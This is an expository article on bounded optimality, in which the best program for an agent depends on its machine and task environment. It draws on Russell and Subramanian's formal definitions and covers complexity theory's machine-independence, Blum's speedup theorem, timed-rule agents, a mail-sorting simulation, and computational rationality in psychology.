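# How far bounded optimality depends on the machine and the environment

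## Agents, machines and the best use of limited computation

Bounded optimality is a standard of rationality for agents with limited time and memory for thinking. An agent meets the standard if no other program its machine can run would do better in the environments the agent was designed for. The idea grew out of decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence, and computer scientists defined it precisely in the 1990s. Because the definition refers to one machine and one class of environments, a faster processor or a tighter deadline may change which program counts as rational. Researchers disagree about how much this dependence matters and whether another definition could avoid it.

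Tournament chess shows why people wanted such a standard. Each player has a clock, and a player whose time runs out loses. A computer could in principle find the best move in any position by searching every line of play to the end of the game, but any real machine would run out of time first. Russell and Subramanian remarked in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that such a program may take 10^50 times too long. A cruder program that looks a few moves ahead, estimates the rest and answers within a minute would beat it.

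### What an agent does and what runs it

To say exactly what went wrong, Russell and Subramanian separate an agent's behaviour from the code and hardware that produce it. At each time step, the agent receives a percept (whatever its sensors deliver) and performs an action. The *agent function* f maps the history of percepts to the action at that step. The action may be null, for instance while the agent is still thinking, so the function captures delays as well as choices. Two players who would choose the same moves have different agent functions if one takes a minute and the other takes a year.

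The *agent program*, written l, is the code that turns percepts into actions. The *machine* M is the device that runs it, with a given speed, memory and instruction set. In each time step, M can execute only a limited number of instructions. It then updates the program's internal state and outputs an action, which may be null. The program and machine together determine an agent function, Agent(l, M).

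An environment E consists of a set of states, a starting state, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives. A utility function U gives a number to each whole history of states. The environment and the utility function together form the *task environment*. U expresses the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. Deadlines come in mostly through U, because a deadline is a time after which acting no longer earns anything. The value of a program is the utility of the history that it brings about:

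V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

Here effects(f, E) is the history that results when an agent with function f acts in E. If the designer expects a range of environments, E stands for the whole class and V for the average value, weighted by the probability of each environment.

One more definition does most of the work. Let L_M be the set of programs that M can run. The behaviours that M can produce in time are then

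Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

The functions feasible on a machine M are a much smaller set than the computable functions. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but it is feasible on M only if some program gives that output when it is due. Perfect play in chess is computable, but Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on a standard personal computer could achieve it under tournament conditions.

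### Four standards of rationality

*Perfect rationality* is the classical standard of economics and philosophy. A perfectly rational agent always acts so as to maximise expected utility, given what it has perceived. In the notation above, its agent function is

f_opt = argmax over all f of V(f, E)

where V(f, E) is the value of an agent function taken by itself, and "argmax" means the f for which that value is highest. The standard does not require omniscience, since the expectation rests on the agent's own information. But M appears nowhere in the formula. The maximisation ranges over every agent function, including those that no machine could implement, and outside trivial environments f_opt usually lies outside Feasible(M).

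Much of early artificial intelligence aimed, in practice, at *calculative rationality*. An agent of this kind eventually finds the choice that was best when it started to think. The standard sets no limit on how long this takes, so the exhaustive chess program meets it even if it forfeits every game by running out of time.

*Metalevel rationality* takes the delay into account. The statistician I. J. Good called it "type II" rationality in 1971 and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". On Russell and Subramanian's reading, the agent must find the best combination of a deliberation and the action it selects. In chess with a time limit for each move, the agent would examine the sequence of positions that leads to the best move, out of all the sequences it could finish in time. Finding that sequence is itself a computation, often harder than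 choosing a move, and metalevel rationality does not count this extra work.

*Bounded optimality* moves the maximisation to programs:

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

A bounded optimal program exists for every machine with finite memory. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that only finitely many programs fit on a finite machine, so one of them, or a few tied programs, must do best. For a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2^26 bits, there are 2^(2^26) possible programs. Most of them do not play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected tournament result. Russell and Subramanian admitted that they could not yet say which.

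### Why the choice is among programs

The argument for this last step is that designers control only programs. A program running on a machine produces the agent's actions and deliberations, so a requirement placed directly on them may be one that no program can meet. Russell goes further, holding that there is no answer to what a bounded agent should do when it cannot calculate what to do, and that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for such an agent. One can still ask which configuration would do best on average over the decisions the agent will face.

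Considering only a single decision also obscures why deliberation is useful. For any one chess position, some very short program plays the best move at once, without searching. That program would be ideal if the designer cared only about that position, and Russell and Subramanian note that metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide in such a case. Deliberation is useful because one program of limited size must handle a great many positions that nobody listed in advance. A program that is best across all of them may play a poor move in some and waste time in others, and still be boundedly optimal.

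The definition of bounded optimality counts the time the agent spends running but not the work of finding its program. Searching 2 to the power 2^26 candidates is infeasible, so proving that the best program exists falls far short of finding it. Bounded optimality is a feasible standard in the sense that some program meets it, but this doesn't mean that anyone can build such a program for a given task.

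### From Simon to Russell and Wefald

The economist Herbert Simon stated the underlying problem in 1955. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory with behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity of real organisms, "in the kinds of environments in which such organisms exist". The problem thus involved both the agent's capacities and its environment from the start. Simon's designs mostly *satisficed*, meaning that they deliberated until they found an option that reached a preset aspiration level. For some problems he could calculate the best level, but Russell and Subramanian object that he left the rest of the agent's design fixed.

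The statistician Leonard Savage raised a related worry in 1967. Someone who bets on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory of subjective probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

In the late 1980s Eric Horvitz, then working on medical decision systems at Stanford, tried to quantify the disutility of computation. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013, the date of the online edition) divides the value of a computation into two parts. The *object-related value*, V_o, comes from better information about the problem, such as the likely outcomes of a treatment. The *inference-related value*, V_i, is the disutility of the computing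 itself, such as the harm of making a physician wait. The comprehensive value is V_c = F(V_o, V_i, φ), where φ is background information about how the two parts interact. A rough approximation can therefore be worth more than a complete analysis when delay is harmful, even for someone who fully accepts probability and utility theory.

Horvitz also used the phrase "bounded optimality" in 1987, for the optimisation of "computational utility" under assumptions about the expected problems and the resources available for reasoning. In 1991, Russell and Eric Wefald called an agent bounded-optimal in a task environment if its program solves the constrained optimisation problem presented by its architecture. Russell and Subramanian's paper gave the formal definitions in 1995.

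### Where the machine and the environment enter

In the formula for l_opt, the machine M limits the candidates to programs in L_M. It also determines how each program behaves, because the same code produces an answer sooner on a faster machine. The task environment then determines how the programs rank.

A toy example from Russell and Subramanian shows how easily the ranking changes. An agent has three decision procedures, each of which recommends an action. Procedure r1 takes 2 seconds and its recommendation has an expected reward of 0.2; r2 takes 5 seconds for a reward of 0.5; and r3 takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The agent may run several in a row, and when the deadline arrives it acts on the best recommendation it has. If the deadline is known, the best program is the most rewarding procedure that finishes in time, which is r2 with 6 seconds available and r3 with 8. On a machine twice as fast,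 r3 finishes in 3.5 seconds, so it is also the best choice with 6 seconds available. Doubling the speed of the machine has the same effect here as halving the speed of the whole environment, so dependence on the machine and dependence on the environment are not always separate problems.

Memory can matter as much as speed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. When unbounded players meet for a fixed number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium. In 1985, Abraham Neyman stated a theorem about players that are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. If the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. Russell and Subramanian consider this a bounded optimality result, though it doesn't go by that name. However,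 it doesn't separate the effect of the machine from that of the environment, because the limit also applies to the opponent, who is part of each player's environment.

### Three senses of robustness

Optimality can survive such changes in more than one sense, the strictest being that *the same program stays best*. Suppose that the deadline in the toy example is unknown but equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and that the agent notices when it arrives. Running r2 and then r3 has an expected reward of 0.25, and no other sequence of the three procedures does better. If the interval is 13 seconds instead, the same sequence is still among the best, with an expected reward of about 0.32.

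A weaker sense is that *the loss stays small*. Running r2 alone also earns 0.25 in the 10-second case, so it is equally optimal there. In the 13-second case it earns about 0.31, only about 5 per cent less than the best sequence. Someone who wants the optimal program will say that the verdict has changed, but an engineer deciding whether to rewrite the code might reasonably disagree.

The third sense is that *the program stays in the same class*. A sorting method whose running time grows in proportion to n log n, for a list of n items, still has that growth rate on a machine ten times slower, and is still in a better class than a method whose time grows as n². Class membership ignores constant factors, so it usually carries over from one machine to another, but it is a poor guide to whether a program will meet a particular deadline. On a machine at half speed, r2 takes 10 seconds instead of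 5, so an agent with 6 seconds to act gets no result from it.

The same program can qualify under one of these senses and fail under another, and the main views of rationality under limited computation do not all use the same sense.

- *Optimality relative to one machine* keeps the definition of l_opt as it stands and accepts that a new machine or environment may call for a new program.
- *Asymptotic optimality* ignores constant factors, and counts a program as good if a machine faster by some fixed factor would let it match every rival once environments are complex enough.
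- *Computation as a cost* puts a price on thinking within the agent's utility, so that the machine matters through what each computation costs.
- *Competition with all efficient programs* asks an agent to do about as well, over time, as any program that keeps within a given limit on computation.

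## How complexity theory classifies problems without fixing the machine

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how the time and memory needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. Its results seldom depend on a particular computer. For example, a sorting method's running time grows at the same rate on a slower machine. Theorists achieve this independence by leaving out information, some of which matters to an agent with a deadline.

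### Growing inputs, worst cases and constant factors

A *problem* in this theory is an infinite collection of questions, such as whether a given number is prime. Each question is an *instance*, and its size n is the length of the input, usually in bits. The collection has to be infinite because a program could store the answers to any finite set of instances. Chess on the ordinary board has finitely many positions, so theorists study a version with n × n squares. Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, cites proofs that chess, Go and checkers on such boards are complete for exponential time, which puts them among the hardest problems solvable in time exponential in n.

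Complexity theory compares programs that answer every instance correctly, so it ranks them only by the resources they use. The usual measure is the *worst-case running time* T_a(n), the largest number of steps that algorithm a takes on any input of size n. This measure makes no assumption about which inputs are likely, whereas average-case complexity needs a probability distribution over inputs.

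Theorists then ignore constant factors and small inputs. A function f(n) is O(g(n)), read "big-O of g", if there are constants c and n0 such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ n0. Suppose a program takes 3n² + 50n + 200 steps. This is at most 4n² for every n ≥ 54, so the running time is O(n²) with c = 4. If each step takes ten times as long on another machine, the running time is still O(n²), with c = 40.

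The growth rate eventually outweighs any fixed difference in speed. If one program needs 100 n log₂ n steps and another needs n² steps, the n² program is more than six times as fast at n = 100. The two are equally fast just below n = 1,000, and at n = 1,000,000 the n log n program is about 500 times as fast. If only the n² program runs on a machine ten times as fast, the crossover moves to just under n = 14,000. However, the n² program is still the better choice for inputs that never exceed a few hundred items, even though it is in the worse class.

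Ignoring constants also has a theoretical justification. Theorists usually define running time with a *Turing machine*, an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules and reads and writes symbols on one or more tapes, one cell of each tape per step. By the *linear speedup theorem*, if a machine with k ≥ 2 tapes solves a problem in f(n) steps on inputs of length n, then for any constant c > 0 another k-tape machine solves it in at most f(n)/c + 2n + 3 steps. The new machine uses a larger alphabet, with one symbol for each block of old symbols, so it does the work of many old steps in one. With c = 10 and an input of 1,000 symbols, a computation of 10 million steps shrinks to about 1 million. Levin therefore notes that time complexity is robust only up to a constant factor.

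The linear speedup theorem makes a Turing machine faster by replacing it with one that has a larger alphabet. Bounded optimality holds the machine fixed, including its alphabet, so an agent's designer can't use the theorem to justify ignoring a factor of ten in running time.

These conventions make it possible to define a best algorithm without mentioning any particular speed. Russell and Subramanian call an algorithm a *classically optimal* if

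there exist k and n0 such that, for every algorithm a′ and every n > n0, T_a(n) ≤ k·T_a′(n)

The quantifiers for the constants k and n0 come before the one for the rival a′, so a single k must work against every rival, including those nobody has invented yet.

### Why polynomial time survives a change of machine

Ignoring constant factors is not enough to compare machines of different designs, because a machine with one tape may take many steps to simulate one step of a machine that can access any memory address directly. Theorists therefore use coarser classes. The class P contains every yes-or-no problem that some Turing machine solves in O(n^k) steps for some fixed k.

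Theorists choose P because of the *invariance thesis*, which Slot and van Emde Boas stated in 1984. The thesis is that reasonable machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial increase in time and a constant-factor increase in memory. *(Leftmost-Outermost) Beta Reduction is Invariant, Indeed* (2016) describes a weaker version, also called the extended Church-Turing thesis, that drops the condition on memory. Both versions remain theses because "reasonable" has no agreed formal definition, but theorists can prove that a particular model qualifies. *The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space* (2019) proves this for a formal language in which computing consists of rewriting expressions.

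Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, list how many steps some standard simulations take. If a machine with many tapes takes T steps, a two-tape machine can simulate it in O(T log T) steps and a one-tape machine in O(T²). A *random-access machine* is an idealised computer with numbered registers and a simple instruction set. Ladha and colleagues state that a multi-tape Turing machine can simulate T of its steps in O(T³) steps, whereas *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2012) gives O(T²). Both bounds are polynomial, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the thesis.

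A short calculation shows why this is enough. Suppose that a program solves a problem in at most a·n^k steps on one machine, and that a second machine can simulate T steps of the first in at most b·T^d steps. On the second machine, the program then takes at most

b·(a·n^k)^d = b·a^d·n^(kd)

steps. Since a, b, k and d are all constants, this is still a polynomial in n. A program that takes n³ steps on the first machine takes about n⁶ on the second if the simulation squares the running time. Negative results carry over too. If no program solves a problem in polynomial time on the second machine, then none does so on the first, because the simulation would turn it into a polynomial-time program for the second. All reasonable machines therefore have the same class P.

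Polynomials also suit the analysis of combined programs, because the product of two polynomials is a polynomial. If a program takes n³ steps and at each one runs a subroutine that takes n² steps, the total is n⁵. Quadratic time lacks this property, because a quadratic program that calls a quadratic subroutine at every step takes n⁴. Ladha and colleagues argue that combining feasible procedures in such ways should give a feasible procedure. They add that the polynomial-time functions form the smallest class that includes the quadratic-time functions and is closed under these combinations.

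In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds independently proposed polynomial time as a mathematical counterpart of efficient computation. The *Cobham-Edmonds thesis* is the claim that a problem is feasible exactly when it is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Edmonds had found an algorithm for maximum matching, the task of choosing as many links as possible in a network so that no two share an endpoint. It runs in O(V²E) time for V nodes and E links, while brute-force search takes O(2^E). For 50 nodes and 200 links, ignoring constants, that is 500,000 steps against more than 10^60.

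P also contains problems whose fastest programs take n^100 steps, which nobody would call feasible. Ladha and colleagues reply that theorists construct such problems to prove that they exist, and that the problems people care about rarely behave this way. Once someone finds a polynomial method, others tend to improve it. Linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, went from a bound of O(n⁴L), where L is the number of bits in the input data, to about O(n^2.38). This pattern is empirical, and Ladha and colleagues conclude that P is a plausible account of feasibility but that they cannot show it to be the only correct one.

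The case against exponential time is stronger because it rests on physics. Levin estimates that the visible universe has room for fewer than 2^306 atoms. A method that takes 2^n steps therefore needs more resources than the universe can supply once n reaches a few hundred, whatever machine runs it.

### Where independence from the machine stops

The invariance thesis allows the exponent to change from one machine to another, and sometimes it must. A palindrome is a string that reads the same forwards and backwards. A machine with two tapes can recognise a palindrome of n symbols in about 3n steps by copying the input to the second tape, returning one head to the start and comparing the two copies in opposite directions. A one-tape machine must repeatedly carry information between the ends of the string. If its head zigzags between them and checks a new pair of symbols on each crossing, it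 takes about n²/4 steps. For a string of 1,000 symbols, the two-tape machine takes about 3,000 steps and the one-tape machine about 250,000. Hennie proved in 1965 that the number of steps on a one-tape machine must grow at least in proportion to n², so no better one-tape program can close this gap.

The zigzag program is therefore classically optimal on a one-tape machine. It can still run on a two-tape machine by leaving the second tape blank, but it is no longer optimal there, because the copying program is faster by a factor that grows with n. So the best algorithm can depend on the machine even when theorists ignore constant factors.

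Levin shows how large a quadratic difference can be by comparing a personal computer with one built around the Sun. The gates of a personal computer together run through about 10^23 clock cycles in a short time. The square of that number is close to the number of photons the Sun emits per second, which he takes as a limit on the solar computer's power.

The thesis also depends on what a machine may do in one step. Starting from 2, a machine can reach a number more than a billion bits long by squaring 30 times. If multiplications and bitwise logical operations each count as one step, however long the numbers are, a machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory. Most theorists believe that this class, PSPACE, is larger than P, though nobody has proved it. Real computers take longer to multiply longer numbers, so theorists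 usually count more steps for operations on longer numbers or exclude the model as unreasonable. Allowing addition but not multiplication in one step distorts the model less, because n additions can lengthen the largest number by at most n bits.

It is harder to decide about machines that might be physically possible. A machine that can flip coins, for example, solves some problems in polynomial time with only a small chance of error. Primality testing was for years a standard example of a problem with a fast randomised method but no known fast deterministic one, until Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a deterministic polynomial-time test. According to Ladha and colleagues, most computer scientists now expect that any problem solvable in polynomial time with coin flips can also be solved in polynomial time without them, but this too is unproven.

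Quantum computers pose the most serious challenge to the invariance thesis. In the 1990s Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer could factor integers in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers, and RSA encryption relies on there being no feasible one. The best known general simulation of a quantum computation on an ordinary Turing machine takes exponential time. If quantum computers count as reasonable machines and factoring is outside P, the invariance thesis is false.

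The evidence has settled neither condition. No proof rules out a fast classical method for factoring, and such a method may appear late, as one did for primality testing. Nor has anyone proved that quantum computers can solve a yes-or-no problem outside P in polynomial time, and a proof would also show that P differs from PSPACE. Ladha and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that several teams, with funding comparable to the Manhattan Project's, were trying to build a quantum computer. Small quantum processors exist, but the thesis is about how running time grows, so a real test requires machines that stay reliable as the inputs grow.

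Ladha and colleagues name Oded Goldreich, Leonid Levin and Gil Kalai as prominent sceptics. Levin treats the thesis as a reason to think that nobody can build a quantum computer. Kalai starts from the view that such a machine is physically impossible and concludes that the thesis is true.

"Reasonable" has no independent definition. Theorists often call a machine reasonable if and only if someone has proved that a deterministic Turing machine can simulate it with polynomial overhead, which makes the thesis true by definition. Any independent criterion would have to settle open problems. For instance, a convincing argument that a machine able to guess correct solutions is reasonable would imply that P = NP, where NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose positive answers a program can check in polynomial time. Complexity theory therefore depends on a family of machines instead of a single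 machine, and theorists choose that family partly so that the results agree.

### Problems with no fastest program

The definition of a classically optimal algorithm does not guarantee that one exists. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some computable problems have none. His *speedup theorem* shows that there is a yes-or-no problem for which any program that solves it in t steps can be replaced by another that takes O(log t) steps on all but finitely many inputs. The new program can be replaced in the same way, and this can be repeated without end. Ignoring constants, a running time of 2^1000 steps falls to 1,000 and then to about 10. Levin notes that the theorem still holds if the logarithm is replaced by any computable function that increases without bound, however slowly.

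In *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971) give a proof that counts tape cells instead of steps. For an exponential speedup, they start with a function h, where h(1) = 1 and h(n) = 2^(h(n−1)) + 1, so its first four values are 1, 3, 9 and 513. They number all Turing machines and build a function φ one input at a time. At input n, they look for the lowest-numbered machine i that is not yet ruled out and uses fewer than h(n − i) cells. If they find one, they rule it out by making φ(n) different from its output, so the machine cannot be computing φ.

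Any machine i that computes φ must use at least h(n − i) cells on all large inputs, since otherwise the construction would have ruled it out. But for any number k, some other machine computes φ in at most h(n − k) cells. Its rules store the early values of φ and a record of which low-numbered machines the construction rules out, so it only has to simulate machines numbered above k, which have smaller memory limits. Setting k = i + 1 gives a machine that uses at most h(n − i − 1) cells, while machine i uses more than 2 to the power of h(n − i − 1).

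Each improvement in this construction comes from storing more facts in the program, so the sequence can continue only if programs can grow without limit. On a machine with finite memory, it stops when the next program no longer fits. Blum's theorem is therefore consistent with every finite machine having a bounded optimal program, but it suggests that the best program may change each time the machine gets more memory.

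Hartmanis and Hopcroft imagine one computer of enormous speed and another that performs one operation every hundred years. They conclude that, for some functions, every program on the fast computer can be replaced by another that finishes sooner on the slow one, once the inputs are large enough. But there is no effective procedure for finding these replacements, and the inputs may have to be far larger than any that people use.

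*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) describes Blum's problems as artificial and reports a widespread belief that no natural problem behaves like them. Levin proved that a program optimal up to a constant factor exists for a wide class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The speedup theorem is therefore no reason to doubt that sorting has a best method, but it does mean that anyone who refers to "the optimal algorithm" for a problem has to show that there is one.

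Theorists can classify a problem even if it has no optimal program. The function φ has none, but every machine that computes it uses a number of cells that grows faster than any polynomial. A Turing machine needs at least one step to reach each new cell, so no Turing machine computes φ in polynomial time. By the invariance thesis, no other reasonable machine does either. In general, a problem belongs to a class if at least one program meets the required bound, whether or not a best program exists. Hartmanis and Hopcroft turned to classes for this reason.

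### What a theory of agents must supply

To be comparably robust, a theory of agents that trade answer quality against delay has to make choices that are settled in complexity theory by the subject matter or by convention.

- *A measure of environment size.* Sorting has an obvious one, the length of the list. For a machine that sorts mail, the rate at which letters arrive, the variety of handwriting and the number of bins might all count. Russell and Subramanian assume some suitable measure n(E) of the complexity of an environment E, and classes of environments in which it has no upper limit. Without unlimited growth, a condition on "every n > n0" may apply to nothing.
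- *A permitted slack.* Complexity theorists allow a constant factor when they compare algorithms and a polynomial when they compare machines. An answer that arrives twice as late may be worthless to an agent, so the theory must specify whether the slack applies to running time, to the speed of the machine or to the utility the agent loses.
- *A class of rivals.* If the rivals include every possible program, there may be no winner, as with Blum's problems. The theory might admit only programs that fit on a given machine, or only those that keep within a time limit. It must also specify whether one amount of slack has to be enough against all of them or whether the amount may vary with the rival.

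## The view that optimality belongs to one machine and one environment

Strict bounded optimality does not allow the slack that complexity theorists do, so a program may stop being optimal when its machine or task environment changes. Russell and Subramanian prove a series of theorems about simple agents that meet this standard. Psychologists later made use of this dependence, because if the best program varies with the machine, people's behavior may be evidence about the machine they think with.

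### The case for naming the machine

Anyone who builds an agent has a particular machine to run it on. The designer of a mail sorter, for example, knows which chip will read the addresses and roughly how fast the letters will arrive. A program that would be best on a chip ten times as fast doesn't help the designer, and one that does tolerably well on every chip may waste some of this chip's capacity. Fixing the machine also guarantees that a best program exists, even for problems like Blum's.

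A proof of bounded optimality also covers what the agent will do, including whether it acts in time. Russell and Subramanian therefore claim that a theorem that gives a bounded optimal design leads directly to an agent that behaves desirably. They compare their method with optimal control theory, in which engineers design a controller for a particular physical system. But control theorists treat the controller's calculations as essentially instantaneous.

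A proof that a program is optimal on one machine does not extend to the next chip, and the best program may exploit peculiarities of its machine that teach us little about others. Russell and Subramanian cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department admits PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. This is a bigger problem for theorists than for engineers.

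### Agents built from timed rules

To show that such proofs are possible, Russell and Subramanian chose a simple kind of agent. Its environment is *episodic*, meaning that the agent faces a series of separate decision problems. Each episode ends with an action, and the environment then resets to a random starting state. The utility of the whole history is the sum of the episodes' utilities, so a program that does better on a single episode also does better overall.

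The agent has a set of decision procedures, called *rules*, r1 to rn, like the three in the earlier toy example. Each rule is a black box with a run time t_i and a quality q_i, which is the expected reward from acting on its recommendation at the start of the episode. A program is a fixed sequence of rules that the machine runs on the same input. The agent acts on the best recommendation it has at the deadline, or at the end of the sequence if that comes first.

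Theorem 1 proves that, with a known deadline, the best program runs only the best rule that finishes in time, as the toy example illustrated. Running other rules first gains nothing, since the agent acts on only one recommendation.

Some tasks have no deadline, but each second costs a fixed amount c, as when someone consults a lawyer or keeps a taxi waiting. The value of a sequence is then its highest quality minus c times its total run time, and the best program is the single rule with the largest q_i − c·t_i (theorem 2). In the toy example, r1, r2 and r3 have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, so at a cost of 0.05 per second their values are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35. Each rule's quality is 0.1 per second of run time, so r3 is best at any cost below 0.1, and above that every rule has a negative value. Doubling the machine's speed has the same effect as halving c, so the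 choice of rule depends only on the ratio of cost to speed.

Sequences become useful when the agent doesn't know the deadline. Russell and Subramanian assume that a special percept, the *herald*, signals the deadline when it arrives, so the agent can act at once. They leave aside the harder case without a herald, which they compare to deciding whether to publish a paper now or improve it and risk losing priority.

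Let P_d(t) be the probability that the deadline has arrived by time t. Let T_i be the time at which the i-th rule of a sequence s finishes, and Q_i the best quality among the first i rules. For a sequence of m rules, the expected value is

V(s) = Σ (i = 1 to m) [P_d(T_(i+1)) − P_d(T_i)] · Q_i

The bracketed term is the probability that the deadline falls after the i-th rule finishes but before the next one does. No rule follows the last one, so P_d(T_(m+1)) is taken to be 1. In the sequence r1 r2, the rules finish at 2 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the sequence's expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

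A designer looking for the best sequence only has to consider those that list their rules in increasing order of quality. If a worse rule follows a better one, deleting the worse rule never lowers the quality of the answer available at any time, so at least one optimal sequence is in this order. With n rules to choose from, this leaves 2^n candidates, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 rules.

Dynamic programming reduces the work much further by building long sequences out of the best shorter ones. Let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with rule r_i finishing at time t. Then

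S(i, t) = max over k < i of [ S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k)·(1 − P_d(t)) ]

where k = 0 stands for the empty sequence, with quality and value 0. Adding r_i after r_k raises the quality of the agent's answer from q_k to q_i, but only if the deadline has not arrived by time t. In the 10-second example, r1 alone is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Adding r2, which finishes at 7 seconds, contributes another 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Adding r3 contributes nothing, because it would finish at 14 seconds, after the latest possible deadline.

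The procedure finds an optimal sequence in O(n²L) time, where L is the sum of all the run times (theorem 3). For 40 rules with run times of 1 to 40 seconds, L is 820 and n²L is about 1.3 million. Some deadline distributions allow faster methods. If the deadline is uniform over an interval longer than L, the procedure takes O(n²) time (theorem 4), and if the interval is shorter, it takes O(n³) (theorem 5). An exponential deadline also takes O(n²) (theorem 6), because the distribution of the time remaining is the same at every moment until the deadline arrives, so the value of the remaining rules doesn't depend on when they start.

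These results weaken the complaint that a new machine requires a new program. For agents of this kind, the designer can enter the new run times and find the new optimum with little computation. However, the theorems show only that a sequence is the best one that can be built from the given rules, which function almost like the machine's instruction set. They don't rule out a better rule for the same chip, or a better program that inspects its intermediate results. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve in larger spaces of programs.

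### The mail-sorting simulation

Russell and Subramanian applied the method to a simulated mail sorter, which reads the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The correct bin earns 1, a wrong bin earns 0, and a reject bin earns a fixed amount. The deadline is the arrival of the next letter. A herald announces this arrival, so the sorter can always dispose of the current letter in time to avoid a jam.

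Forty of the rules were neural networks, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that ran for t seconds read a code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59 per cent at 1 second, 93 per cent at 3 seconds and over 99 per cent at 6. Another rule took no time and recommended rejection. Russell and Subramanian compared the best sequence with the best single network because an existing sorter used a single network on a chip. They also tried two rules of thumb, which chose the network that would finish before the next letter arrived in 50 and 90 per cent of cases respectively.

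The best sequence and the best single network both earned the most per second when about 6 letters arrived each minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7 per cent more, with no extra hardware. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer of them, as a quick network had usually produced some answer before the deadline.

Each rule of thumb worked only in part of the range. The 90 per cent rule did badly when the average gap between letters was 3 seconds or less, but matched the best single network once the gap exceeded 4 seconds. The 50 per cent rule matched that network at gaps of up to 2 seconds and did far worse above 5. A designer who tuned either rule on one mail stream could easily have misjudged how well it would work on another.

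In a separate test, the average gap stayed at 20 seconds while the spread varied. The best sequence performed about equally well at every spread, and it outperformed the best single network as the spread grew. Russell and Subramanian attribute this to the agent not having to commit to one network. But their method constructs a sequence for a given arrival pattern, so the results measure what a designer gains by optimising for each pattern. They don't measure how well one fixed sequence copes with patterns it was not built for.

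### What happens when the machine changes speed

The three-rule example is small enough to check this. The figures below follow from the formula for V(s), though Russell and Subramanian do not report them. The deadline is again equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. Halving the machine's speed doubles every run time, and doubling its speed halves them.

| Program | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed |
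|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| r2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| r3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| r2 r3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| r1 r2 r3 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.435 |
| Best possible | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.455 |

No program is best at all three speeds, so in the strictest sense optimality is not robust to changes in speed. Program r2 is optimal on the normal machine but worthless at half speed, where it finishes only at the last possible deadline.

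The graded sequence r1 r2 r3 is much less sensitive to machine speed. It ties for best at half and normal speed, and at double speed it earns about 4 per cent less than the best program. Its largest loss across all speeds is about 8 per cent, at 1.4 times normal speed, where it earns 0.32 and the best program earns 0.35. The sequence r2 r3 is among the best at every speed from 0.7 times normal upwards, but it earns nothing at half speed. A designer who fears a slower machine therefore has a good reason to include r1, and loses little by including it if the machine turns out to be fast.

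The table also describes some changes in the environment. On the normal machine, a deadline spread evenly over the first 5 seconds gives the results in the half-speed column, and one spread over 20 seconds gives those in the double-speed column.

Other changes cause much larger losses. If the deadline always falls at exactly 5 seconds, r2 earns 0.5 on the normal machine, while r1 r2 r3 earns only 0.2, because running r1 first delays the end of r2 until 7 seconds. The longer program therefore loses 60 per cent, compared with at most 8 per cent in the table. The losses in the table are small only because the deadline is spread evenly. Russell and Subramanian build a "universal" program from the same rules to handle any deadline, but it needs a machine four times as fast.

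### Limits as an explanation of behaviour

Psychologists have the reverse of the engineer's problem, since they can observe what people do but do not know the machine. Experiments since the late 1960s have found that people's judgements depart systematically from logic, probability theory and expected utility theory. An essay on the website Edge suggests that researchers may be comparing people with the wrong standard, and that some apparent errors are what the best program for a limited mind would produce.

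Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, turn this idea into a method. A researcher specifies an *optimal program problem*, made up of a hypothetical machine, the environment to which the person has adapted, and a utility function. The researcher then works out which program has the highest expected utility on that machine and compares its behaviour with people's. The researcher has to search for the program, but the person only has to run it, perhaps after evolution or practice has found it.

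In one example, participants did two tasks at once, naming the pitch of a tone aloud and pressing a key in response to a visual pattern. They earned more money for answering quickly but lost points if the key press came before the spoken answer. The ideal was to press the key just after speaking, but mental processes vary in duration, so a very short gap risked reversing the order.

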